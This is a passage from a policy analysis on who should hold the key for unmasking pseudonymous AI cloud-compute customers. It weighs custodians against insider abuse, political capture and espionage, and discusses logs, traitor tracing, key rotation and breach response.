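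The board's statute does not expressly restrict removal. In May 2025 a district judge still ruled the dismissals unlawful, reasoning that removal at will conflicted with the board's design as a nonpartisan, expert body, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The government appealed, arguing that Congress had given members no clear protection from removal and was unlikely to have created any when it rewrote the statute in 2007, according to the summary of its brief in MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025).

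The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended the reinstatement that July. In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The dispute appears to have still been open on 13 November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the members. By then almost 22 months had passed since the dismissals, nearly as long as the regulator in the invented scheme keeps its reports. Even a win for the members would come too late for most of the customers whose reports were on file at the time of the dismissals.

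Bodies that can only advise are no safer from political control. The same administration disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board while the board was investigating the Salt Typhoon hack of telephone companies, according to Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security*.

If a board like these were the sole custodian, losing its quorum would stop all unmasking, whereas if it held one of five shares, the other four holders could still unmask customers. Losing a quorum is more dangerous when the board only supervises the custodian, because the unmaskings would continue with nobody checking them. A cloud statute should let a single remaining member, or the staff, inspect the log and report to the legislature.

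Capture can also come through new legislation. He and colleagues warn that a tracing power meant for serious crime may spread to minor offences, civil disputes or routine surveillance. Once a legislature had allowed these uses, keyholders who only check that an order is valid would have to help with all of them. He and colleagues recommend periodic reviews and expiry dates for the tracing power, which would at least force legislators to vote again.

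### Whether developers have reason to fear retaliation

A pseudonym matters more if the government might punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Anthropic's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

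The government argued that a supplier able to influence how its models behave is a security risk in itself. The argument is serious because a military can't easily plan around a tool that someone else might change or restrict. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court accepted it by two votes to one. In August, however, a federal court in California had held that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

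The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply different laws. They do not settle whether the Pentagon mainly wanted to protect itself or to punish a critic. A pseudonym would not have helped Anthropic, because it was negotiating under its own name. Neither dispute concerned confidential customer records.

The case does give developers reason to be cautious about who holds the key. An official in a dispute with Larkspur would gain leverage by learning how much computing power it rents and when its next training run ends. The statute would forbid opening the record for that purpose, but as Bash found with intelligence reports, a senior official can nearly always give a plausible reason. Developers would be sensible to want at least one keyholder the president cannot dismiss or deprive of contracts. The large cloud providers therefore could not be the only safeguard,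 since they sell to the government too.

### When industry does the capturing

Companies would usually want the custodian to open fewer records, open them late, or warn the customer. In 2008 the US Interior Department's inspector general reported on a programme that collected oil and gas royalties in the form of fuel, and found that nearly a third of its staff had socialised with and accepted gifts from the companies they dealt with. Those staff did business with oil companies every week, whereas a key custodian would have almost no reason to meet its customers. The regulating agency would have reason to, and its analysts might hope for jobs at the companies they monitor.

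If a levy on providers funded the custodian, the largest providers would have a strong interest in its budget even if they couldn't set it. A large provider could also press for a friendly appointment to the custodian's board. Publishing how long each keyholder took to answer each order would help reveal such influence. If the provider association answered most orders in four hours but took two days whenever a major AI developer was involved, someone should investigate the delay.

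The five candidates have different weaknesses:

| Candidate | Insider abuse | Political control | Industry control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Many staff already know the name | Government can threaten contracts and licences | Complete |
| Regulating agency | Moderate, if few staff can use the key | High | Moderate, through lobbying and jobs |
| Court | Few staff, but weak internal inspection | Low for judges, who have life tenure | Low |
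| Independent custodian | Low with two-person approval | Depends on who can dismiss its head | Depends on who funds it |
| Split key | Very low | Low only if one government can't direct enough keyholders | Low, unless an industry body has a veto |

The ratings are judgements, and the conditions in them matter more than the labels.

### Logs and late publication

A log deters misuse only if the people it records can't rewrite it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry ends with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the device sends its latest fingerprint to the court and the privacy body every day, the custodian can't alter last month's entries without creating a mismatch. The device should also write an entry on days when nothing happens, so switching it off leaves a visible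 gap.

Such a log would have helped only modestly in the four insider cases, because the improper lookups resembled ordinary work. It would be much more useful in a cloud scheme, where every opening needs a matching court order. But it can't record an opening made outside the device, and a captured custodian may ignore what it shows.

Publication lets people outside the custodian's control look for abuse. Wagner and colleagues expect the delayed disclosures in their anonymity network to let the public notice patterns of abuse. They also want a way to withdraw an agency's access if it abuses the system. A cloud statute could do this by suspending the agency's right to file requests, except for emergency requests that a judge has approved first.

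A duty to publish can fail when it falls on the people whom publication might embarrass. US law set a September 2026 deadline for declassifying an opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Baratta (2026) wrote in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the director of national intelligence appeared to be withholding the opinion, which might strengthen the case for reform. The privacy group EPIC sued for its release. Rijo (2026) reported in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* that the opinion was 72 days overdue while Congress was considering whether to renew the surveillance law concerned.

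A cloud scheme should therefore publish its files by default. The custodian's system could remove the customer's name and code from each file and release it after, say, 12 months, unless a judge had ordered a further delay. An official who wanted to keep a file secret would then have to ask a judge, and could not do it just by missing a deadline.

### Telling the customer

Customers are the most likely to recognise when the reason for unmasking them is absurd. US wiretap law generally requires the court to notify the people named in an order within 90 days after the wiretap ends, though a judge can postpone this. A cloud statute could set the same deadline for notifying unmasked customers.

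Somebody has to know whom to notify. In China's agent-identity system, He and colleagues point out, neither agency knows that a person has been identified, so only the authority that combined the two halves could tell them. Threshold keyholders couldn't notify the customer either, because they never see the name. The simplest solution is for the court to send the provider a notice addressed to C-117, which the provider must forward to Larkspur, so that notification doesn't depend on the agency that asked for the name.

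Notice would do most to restrain a captured agency, because it gives someone outside the government a reason to complain and the facts to support the complaint, but it would not restrain an insider who never asked for an order. The tax agency could notify Littlejohn's victims only after investigators had worked out whose data he took.

### Catching a keyholder who sells a share

When a key is split in the ordinary way, a keyholder can sell its share with little fear of being caught, because the buyer has no reason to reveal who sold it. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) proposes schemes that can expose the seller.

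In the toy 3-of-5 split of the key 11, suppose keyholders 1 and 2 put their shares into a program and sell it. The program calculates the key once the buyer adds a third share. An investigator who obtains the program can enter made-up values for keyholder 3's share. With 14 it returns 11, and with 15 it returns 12, so increasing the input by 1 increases the answer by 1.

That step identifies the sellers. It is the weight that the program gives to keyholder 3's share, and the weight depends on whose shares are already inside:

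| Sellers | Step in the answer (modulo 17) |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 15 |
| 1 and 5 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 9 |
| 2 and 5 | 12 |
| 4 and 5 | 10 |

A real seller would try to write a program that refused suspicious inputs or sometimes gave wrong answers, so practical schemes need more elaborate tests. The schemes also have to stop a dishonest investigator from framing an innocent keyholder.

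If three keyholders collude, they can rebuild the key and sell it, and the key itself doesn't show who sold it. Boneh, Partap and Rotem addressed this in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* (2024). In their design, a program that can open records can be traced to at least some of the keyholders who made it, even if there were enough of them to open records on their own.

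Investigators can begin tracing only once they have the program, and a buyer who uses it quietly will not hand it over. Tracing may be most useful in undercover tests, in which an auditor offers to buy a share, because a keyholder that knows about such tests can't be sure that any buyer is genuine. Even a successful trace identifies the organisation but not the guilty employee, and it can't distinguish a share that a hacker stole from one that a clerk sold. Tracing also does not deter a keyholder whose government has ordered the misuse and will not prosecute it.

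### The auditor who can join both halves

Splitting the records creates a conflict between auditing and privacy. In the earlier example, the codes office knows that C-117 is file 58, and the names office knows that file 58 is Larkspur. To check an unmasking from beginning to end, an auditor would compare the two offices' logs and would then know that C-117 is Larkspur. The same problem arises in China's system, where, as He and colleagues acknowledge, each agency may log its own step but no one, not even an oversight body, can currently combine the two logs.

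Checking past unmaskings this way would expose only about five customers a year to the auditor. But to confirm that every record is correct and that nobody has opened one secretly, the auditor would need access to both offices' lists, and could use them to unmask all 200 customers. The auditor would then be the single custodian that the split was meant to avoid, and a thief, or an official with an order, would have to approach only the auditor.

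Much of the work doesn't need both halves. For each opening, the codes office can give the auditor the order number, the code and the file number. The names office can give the order number and the file number, but not the name. The auditor compares both with the court's list:

| Source | Order | Code | File | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | 14 | C-117 | – | – |
| Codes office | 14 | C-117 | 58 | – |
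| Names office | 14 | – | 58 | Withheld |

The auditor would see if the codes office looked up C-122 instead, if the names office opened file 61, or if the names office recorded a sixth opening in a year with five orders. These checks reveal no customer's name, as long as the file numbers are random. The auditor can't tell whether the names office returned the right name for file 58, or whether either office left an opening out of its log.

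The auditor can test for wrong names by opening a random sample of records. If 10 of the 200 records are wrong, a sample of 10 has a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one is wrong, the chance is 5 per cent. Sampling can reveal widespread carelessness, but it will probably miss a single record that someone altered on purpose. Sampling also exposes 10 real customers to the auditor, who can avoid this by setting up test companies.

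He and his colleagues suggest an oversight body that could demand and compare both logs under its own legal restrictions. That would be reasonable if the body could compare them only to investigate a particular suspected abuse, with a judge's approval, and had to destroy the combined record afterwards. A threshold key avoids much of the conflict because the keyholders' logs show which sealed record they opened, and under which order, without naming the customer.

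### What would settle the question

No one has compared the five candidates doing the same job, and a live scheme would produce evidence slowly. Even if a custodian handled five requests a year without error, that would be little evidence of how it would handle an improper request, since most requests may be proper.

Sending defective orders as drills would produce evidence much faster. An evaluator could send the same mixture of valid and defective orders to a provider's compliance team, an agency's unmasking office, a court office, an independent custodian and a group of keyholders. A custodian that wrongly obeyed 5 per cent of defective orders would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 60 of them without a mistake. At one defective order a week, that test would take 14 months. Undercover offers to buy customers' names would test honesty, though the evaluator would need legal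 permission to make them.

For insider abuse, the most useful figures would be how many people can look up a customer's name on their own, how many improper lookups each organisation finds, and how long it takes to find them. Organisations would have to report cases they caught early as well as those that reached the press. Otherwise a candidate with good detection would look worse than one that noticed nothing.

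Drills can't show how a custodian behaves when a president wants a name. Only real refusals can show that, including who refused, whether they kept their jobs, and whether the government got the name another way. Court decisions on the privacy board and similar bodies would also help. Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, reported that an appeals court panel was weighing removals at two obscure government boards in November 2026, after *Slaughter*. A ruling on a body that neither makes rules nor brings lawsuits would be especially relevant to a custodian of the key.

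China's system may supply the first figures from a large working system that splits the tracing power between two agencies. He and colleagues have promised to report how often authorities use that power, if the government clears the number for release. They may be able to give only a range, and outsiders can't inspect the system to check it. They have also promised not to treat a count of zero as a success, since it could mean either that the system deters misuse or that hardly anyone uses it. It would be more informative to report how many traces one of the two agencies refused and what happened next.

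## Where they part: espionage and the damage a stolen key does

Named usage reports would help a foreign intelligence service choose which company to break into and when. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models vulnerable to Chinese and other state-backed hackers, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Anthropic replied that the reviewers, from the RAND Corporation, had no access to its systems. An intelligence service that had a front company among the cloud customers would also want to know whether the regulator had asked for that company's name.

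### Why a stored key attracts thieves

The classic objection to keeping such a key dates from the 1990s, when governments wanted access to the keys for encrypted messages. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) argued that a stored key creates a second way into the data, which the data's owner cannot control or monitor. Keeping many people's keys in one place also makes that place worth an expensive attack. Each encrypted message would also have to carry a pointer to its key, which could help thieves as well as the police find it.

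Storing keys also exposes old records. Many systems encrypt each conversation with a temporary key and then destroy the key, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last month's conversations. A scheme that lets officials open old records has to give up this protection, which is called forward secrecy. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) made the point again when American and British leaders revived the demand for access, warning that if the police want to look back over a year of data, that whole year is at risk. The regulator in the invented scheme looks back 24 months, so by the same reasoning two years of records would be at risk.

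Much of the 1997 argument was about scale. It assumed thousands of key-holding organisations and more than 17,000 American law enforcement bodies, with two hours to answer each request at any time of day. A cloud scheme with 200 customers, one requesting agency and five requests a year avoids most of that complexity and haste, but it still has a concentrated target because one key could open every record.

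The two cases also differ because the provider already knows Larkspur's name, whereas in the 1990s only the sender and recipient could read a message encrypted without a stored key. The objection therefore favours leaving names with providers over creating any new custodian. It doesn't favour sending names to the regulator in plain text, which would be easier to steal than sealed records.

### Whether a split removes the target

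He and colleagues answer this objection when they defend China's two-agency system. They argue that because each agency has only half of the record, a thief who breaks into only one of them can't identify who is behind an AI agent. They concede that the split only partly addresses the worry about complexity. It doesn't address the worry that building a tracing system makes tracing normal.

In 1997, Abelson and colleagues accepted that splitting keys could lower the risk but expected it to at least double the custodians' costs. They also warned that the system for assembling the parts, and the whole key once assembled, would be new weak points. In 2015 they added that demands for rapid access would make it impractical to split keys or keep them offline.

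Five requests a year leave time for both precautions, and threshold decryption never assembles the key. But someone still has to receive the names. In China, that is the legal authority that ordered the trace. In a cloud scheme, it would be the agency, which would hold the names of all unmasked customers in one file no matter how many bodies share the key. Splitting the key therefore gives more protection to the 195 customers who have not been unmasked than to the five under inquiry.

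Those five may interest a spy most. Abelson and colleagues recount that Chinese agents who hacked Google got into its database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which of their own people the US government was watching. The agency should keep its file of names on a separate system and delete each name when the inquiry ends. Requests need the same care, because a front company that knew its own code could use a list of codes under investigation to learn whether it was a target.

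### What intruders have reached

| Target | Attacker | What the attacker reached | How long | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Greece, 2004–05 | Unknown | Calls of about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister | Ten months | Some text messages went astray |
| US court filing system, 2020 | Three hostile foreign groups, according to a congressional committee chairman | Possibly sealed filings | Not public | The courts disclosed it in January 2021, during a security review |
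| US court filing system, 2025 | Reportedly Russia, at least in part | Sealed files, possibly including informants' names | Not public | Courts reportedly grasped the scale in early July |
| State and Commerce Department email, 2023 | A group based in China | Mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the Commerce Secretary's | At least six weeks | A State Department alert on unusual log entries |
| US Treasury, 2024 | Chinese state hackers, according to the Treasury | Office computers and unclassified files, including in the sanctions office | Up to about three months | A software supplier warned the Treasury |
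| US telephone companies, 2024 onwards | Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group | Call records, some calls, and information about court-ordered wiretaps | A year or more at some companies | Investigators found it in 2024, but few details are public |

The 2023 email theft began with a stolen key. When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, Microsoft issues a digital pass and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had one of these keys, so they could make their own passes and open other people's mailboxes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a software flaw made it work on government accounts too. Microsoft stopped replacing such keys in 2021 after a replacement caused an outage, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023. Microsoft never established how the hackers got it.

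Hackers also used a stolen key to take files from the Treasury. The key belonged to BeyondTrust's remote-support service, which technicians used to work on Treasury computers. Even perfect security on the Treasury's own network might not have stopped them. A custodian faces the same danger from whoever maintains its device.

These two cases show a weakness in programming every keyholder's device to obey a judge's digital signature. A thief who stole the court's signing key could write orders that all five devices would accept, so dividing the unmasking key wouldn't help. Abelson and colleagues warned in 1997 that a thief with an officer's signature key could forge requests for many other keys. Each keyholder should therefore confirm the order number with the court by telephone. The devices should also refuse to open more than two records a week without a manual override. At that rate, even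 a thief with perfect forgeries would need 100 weeks to open all 200 customers' records.

Another resemblance between the telephone cases and a cloud scheme is that intruders used or reached systems built for lawful access. The National Security Agency found security problems in every telephone switch with built-in wiretapping that manufacturers submitted for testing, according to Abelson and colleagues. Vodafone Greece had not ordered the wiretapping features that arrived in a software upgrade, so it lacked the tools to audit them. An attacker switched on the features, and the company had no log that would have shown it.

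The court breaches are a reason not to run the key device on a court's ordinary network. After the 2020 breach, federal courts told lawyers to file their most sensitive documents on paper or on portable drives, and kept them on computers with no network connection. Hackers still reportedly reached sealed files in 2025 through weaknesses that the courts had known about for five years. The filing system has to be online because lawyers across the country use it, but a device that opens five records a year doesn't need to be.

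### The 2026 cases

In August 2026 the FBI disabled tools that a China-linked group had used against NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate, the Justice Department and others (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies*). The campaign had run for nearly eight years, according to *FBI Seizes Chinese Hacker Platforms That Targeted NASA And The Senate* (Leong, 2026). Being targeted doesn't mean an agency was breached, but the group's targets look much like a list of candidate keyholders.

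In December the New York Times reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had broken into several US agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. They used an AI tool called Artex, which lets attackers target several organisations in quick succession, according to AsiaOne. China's government routinely denies such accusations. If the report is right, tools like this make it more important that keyholders run different systems.

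On 19 November, someone reportedly broke into the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country share (Greig, 2026, *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*). The FBI did not comment, and nobody had publicly established who was responsible. The breach could affect anyone who had an arrest record or had been reported missing (Sabin, 2026, *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk*). The database is valuable to investigators because so many forces can search it, but that access also gives an intruder many places to start, whereas the key device needs only one or two connections.

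Courts also had two incidents in October. A hack of Arizona's court system exposed the data of 1.3 million people after someone clicked a link in an email, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Arizona court hack leads to theft of over 1 million American's data*. United States Courts announced in *Cybersecurity Incident Disrupting Bankruptcy Court Operations* (2026) that an attack on a contractor, BAE Systems, had disrupted the system that sends notices for every federal bankruptcy court. BAE said the attackers extracted no data, according to Greig (2026), in *Federal bankruptcy courts contractor says no data stolen during cyber intrusion*. The notice system was down for about two weeks, and the courts declared an emergency so that judges could extend deadlines.

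An attacker could harm a cloud scheme in the same way without stealing anything. A hacker who had hijacked Larkspur's account, or a sanctioned company using a front, would benefit if nobody could open a record for two weeks. A 3-of-5 key would still work if two keyholders were offline, but a single custodian would need a working backup somewhere else.

Counting these cases is a poor way to rank the candidates. Federal agencies and courts appear often partly because they are large, run many systems and face pressure to disclose break-ins. No independent custodian of customers' names appears, but none is known to exist. The list also omits undetected break-ins. The cases do show that capable attackers get into all kinds of organisations and often stay for months, so a scheme should limit what they can take once inside.

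### What each theft is worth

Suppose the regulator keeps the coded reports and the sealed identity records in separate databases, while the custodian has the key. The damage depends on which of the three a thief gets:

| The thief has | The thief learns |
|---|---|
| The key | Nothing yet |
| The sealed records | Roughly how many customers there are |
| The coded reports | The usage of 200 unnamed customers, a few of whom are easy to guess |
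| The key and the sealed records | Which company has which code, but not what it used |
| All three | The names behind all 4,800 reports |

The word "yet" matters because a spy service can keep what it steals first and wait for the rest. Suppose that each year it has a 5 per cent chance of stealing the key and a separate 5 per cent chance of copying both of the regulator's databases. The chance that it does both in the same year is only 0.25 per cent. Over ten years, though, it has a 40 per cent chance of getting the key at least once and the same chance of getting the databases. If the key never changes, the chance that it gets both is therefore 16 per cent.

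A thief may also be able to learn the names without the unmasking key or the sealed records. If a secret formula produces the codes, someone who steals it can run likely companies' names through it and look for matching codes in the reports. The body that assigns codes therefore needs protection as good as the custodian's.

### Changing the keys and the codes

Replacing the key regularly seems to be one way to limit the damage. The custodian could publish a new public key each month, and providers would use it to seal that month's 200 identity records. A thief who stole only the March key could open only the March records.

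With lasting codes, those 200 records are enough. The March record for C-117 contains the name Larkspur, and C-117 also appears on the other 23 months' reports. One month's key therefore names every customer and exposes the whole history. Monthly keys limit the theft only if the codes change every month too:

| | One lasting key | A new key each month |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting codes | 4,800 reports | 4,800 reports |
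| New codes each month | 4,800 reports | 200 reports |

Even 200 reports is an optimistic estimate, because the thief could link some customers' codes across months by comparing their chip use. If one customer uses exactly 4,000 chips in March and a customer with a new code uses exactly 4,000 in April, they are probably the same company. If the thief could follow half the customers through all 24 months this way, the March key would let them identify the customers behind 2,500 reports: 100 × 24 for that half, plus the other half's 100 reports from March.

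Monthly codes would make the regulator's work much harder. The regulator would miss jumps like Larkspur's, and it couldn't tell a steady customer from a series of new ones or add up the computing used in a four-month training run. An investigator who wanted a customer's full history would need to open 24 records instead of one.

Codes that last a few months are a better compromise. Over two years, lasting codes let the regulator compare each month with the one before 23 times for each customer. If the code and the key change together every three months, there are eight codes, each of which allows two comparisons, or 16 in all:

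| Life of each code and key | Reports that one stolen key names | Comparisons the regulator keeps, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 200 | 0 |
| 3 months | 600 | 16 |
| 6 months | 1,200 | 20 |
| 12 months | 2,400 | 22 |
| 24 months | 4,800 | 23 |

Three-month codes cut the damage from one stolen key to an eighth and keep about 70 per cent of the comparisons. They still hide slow growth over a year or two, and a customer who knew the changeover date could wait until then to expand. Providers could catch a sudden expansion at the changeover by flagging any customer whose usage had more than tripled since the previous month. They shouldn't repeat the previous month's exact figure, since anyone could use it to match the old code to the new one.

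None of this helps if the thief takes all the keys at once. Each key has to be kept as long as the regulator keeps the reports, so with three-month keys the custodian holds eight at any time. If all eight are in one device, a thief who can copy one can probably copy the rest. The custodian could instead keep the latest key in the device and the other seven in a safe. A remote hacker could then unmask the customers in at most 600 reports, but an official who needed an older record would wait perhaps a day for someone to fetch the key.

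A stored key can be stolen, but the threat ends once the custodian has destroyed every copy, as Abelson and colleagues wrote. A key that providers used in the first quarter of 2027 has no lawful use after March 2029, when the regulator deletes the last report from that quarter. If the custodian destroys the key then, a spy who copied the records in 2027 has about two years to get it, rather than unlimited time. The regulator could shorten that window by keeping reports for only 12 months. This would halve the number of reports at risk from a stolen master key, to 2,400, but would also halve the history available to an investigator.

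Neither changing keys nor deleting old reports protects against an intruder who is still inside and copies everything as it arrives. With a master key and lasting codes, a spy who went unnoticed for ten months, like the one in Greece, would get the 4,800 reports already on file and 2,000 new ones.

### After a theft

Suppose the custodian discovers that someone has copied the master key. It should act in this order:

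1. Disconnect the device and preserve its logs for investigators.
2. Generate a new key on different hardware, in case the old hardware was the way in.
3. Have every provider issue new codes and seal new records with the new key.
4. Reseal or delete the old records, then destroy the old key.
5. Have providers tell all 200 customers what the thief may know.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If providers replaced the key but kept the codes, the thief would still know that C-117 was Larkspur and could read every later report that leaked. The regulator also mustn't keep a list matching old codes to new ones where an intruder could find it, so it can't follow a customer's trend across the date of the theft. Changing the codes on a schedule would make a change after a theft less disruptive, because providers would already have practised it.

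The notice should be the same for every customer. If the thief also took the agency's file of unmasked names, a special warning to the companies named in it would reveal that they were under investigation. After a warning, Larkspur could postpone its next training run, tighten access to its model weights and tell its staff to expect convincing fake messages from its provider. Customers can't take these steps until they hear about the theft, so the statute should require a notice within days, even if investigators don't yet know exactly what the thief took.

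Once a stolen key has exposed customers' names, nothing can make them secret again. In 2011 thieves stole the secret starting values behind RSA's security tokens, small devices that generate login codes. RSA could replace the tokens, but a company can't change its identity every time someone links it to its past activity. Abelson and colleagues wrote that the theft of US government personnel records gave outsiders leverage "for many years to come".

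The FBI now has this problem with its own staff. In September 2026 a hacking group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility for stealing employees' data. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance* that the files showed which analysts worked on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. Police have arrested several people, according to Greig, but arrests don't retrieve every copy. Even if the FBI moves an analyst to other work, a foreign service that has the files will still know what the analyst did before.

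#### Records copied now and opened later

A thief who has only the sealed records may one day read them by breaking the encryption. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. In a joint statement with other US officials, it added that the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to AsiaOne. A spy service that expects to have better ways to break encryption later has reason to copy sealed records today.

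Replacing the key and deleting the originals would not protect those copies. Splitting the key wouldn't help either, because the thief would attack the encryption, not the keyholders. Providers could seal each name twice, with two unrelated kinds of encryption, so that a thief would have to break both. Keeping the sealed records offline and apart from the reports would also help, since the records are needed only about five times a year.

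The harm from late decryption depends on how long the information stays useful to a spy. The end date of a training run is worthless a few months after it passes. But it might still matter in ten years that a company with a bland name belonged to a foreign government, or that a company was secretly training military models. Provider custody protects best against late decryption, because it creates no sealed records for anyone to copy.

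### Chance and damage together

A fair comparison multiplies the chance of a break-in by what the thief would get. Suppose four providers have 50 customers each, customers keep lasting codes, and the agency stores the reports and the sealed records. Suppose also that every organisation has a 5 per cent chance each year of a break-in that gives the thief everything it holds.

Each provider has names and usage figures for 50 customers over 24 months, equivalent to 1,200 named reports. If each of the four providers has a 5 per cent chance of a theft each year, they lose an average of 240 reports a year between them, whoever has the unmasking key. The table shows what each custodian adds to this baseline. The last column also includes a 1 per cent chance each year of a single attack that reaches every government body.

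| Who holds the key | Where a thief must break in | Reports added a year, separate break-ins | Reports added a year, with the shared attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | – | 0 | 0 |
| Agency | The agency | 240 | 286 |
| Court office | The court office and the agency | 12 | 60 |
| Private custodian on its own systems | The custodian and the agency | 12 | 14 |
| Any 3 of 5, including three public bodies | Three keyholders and the agency | 0.3 | 48 |
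| Two public bodies and one outsider | Those three and the agency | 0.2 | 5 |

If the agency holds the key, the average loss doubles, because one break-in yields both the key and the reports. Giving the key to any other body removes about 95 per cent of that added loss. If break-ins are separate events, splitting the key protects only about 12 more reports a year than giving it to a single outside custodian, compared with the 240 that the providers would lose anyway.

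The ranking changes once the shared attack is included, and a 3-of-5 key that three public bodies can use by themselves does worse than one private custodian whose systems share nothing with the government's. Requiring an outsider to take part cuts the average from 48 to about 5. The Microsoft key opened mailboxes at 22 organisations, and Artex reportedly helped hackers into several agencies, so the 1 per cent figure may well be too low.

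Changing the codes and keys every three months, and keeping the older keys in a safe, would reduce the agency's figure from 240 to about 30. It would also help the other custodians and stop a spy from using a stolen key on records stolen many years earlier or later, a risk the yearly figures don't include. A country that insisted on agency custody would therefore gain more from changing codes than a country with a well-designed split key would.

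An average also doesn't show how many reports are lost at once. For the court office, an average of 12 reports a year means losing all 4,800 together about every 400 years, whereas each loss at a provider affects a quarter of the customers. A legislature that fears one catastrophic leak might accept smaller, more frequent ones. Some reports are also more sensitive than others. Losing 24 reports on a company about to finish an important model could do more harm than losing several hundred on steady, well-known customers.

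The figures depend most on the 5 per cent, which is invented and surely not the same for every candidate. Real break-ins are too rare to correct it quickly, since an organisation with a 5 per cent annual risk would suffer one about every 20 years. A single team of hired hackers could produce evidence sooner by attacking each candidate's system with a dummy key inside, and recording whether they copied the key, whether they could forge an order, and how long the staff took to notice. The team should also attack all the keyholders in one campaign, because separate tests wouldn't reveal a weakness they share.

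A live scheme could use trap companies to measure thefts that nobody has noticed. If providers sealed the names of ten convincing but fictitious customers among the 200 real ones, any approach to a fictitious company would suggest that someone had opened its record without permission. A thief who approached 20 of the companies at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one trap, but a spy who only read the names would not trigger any.
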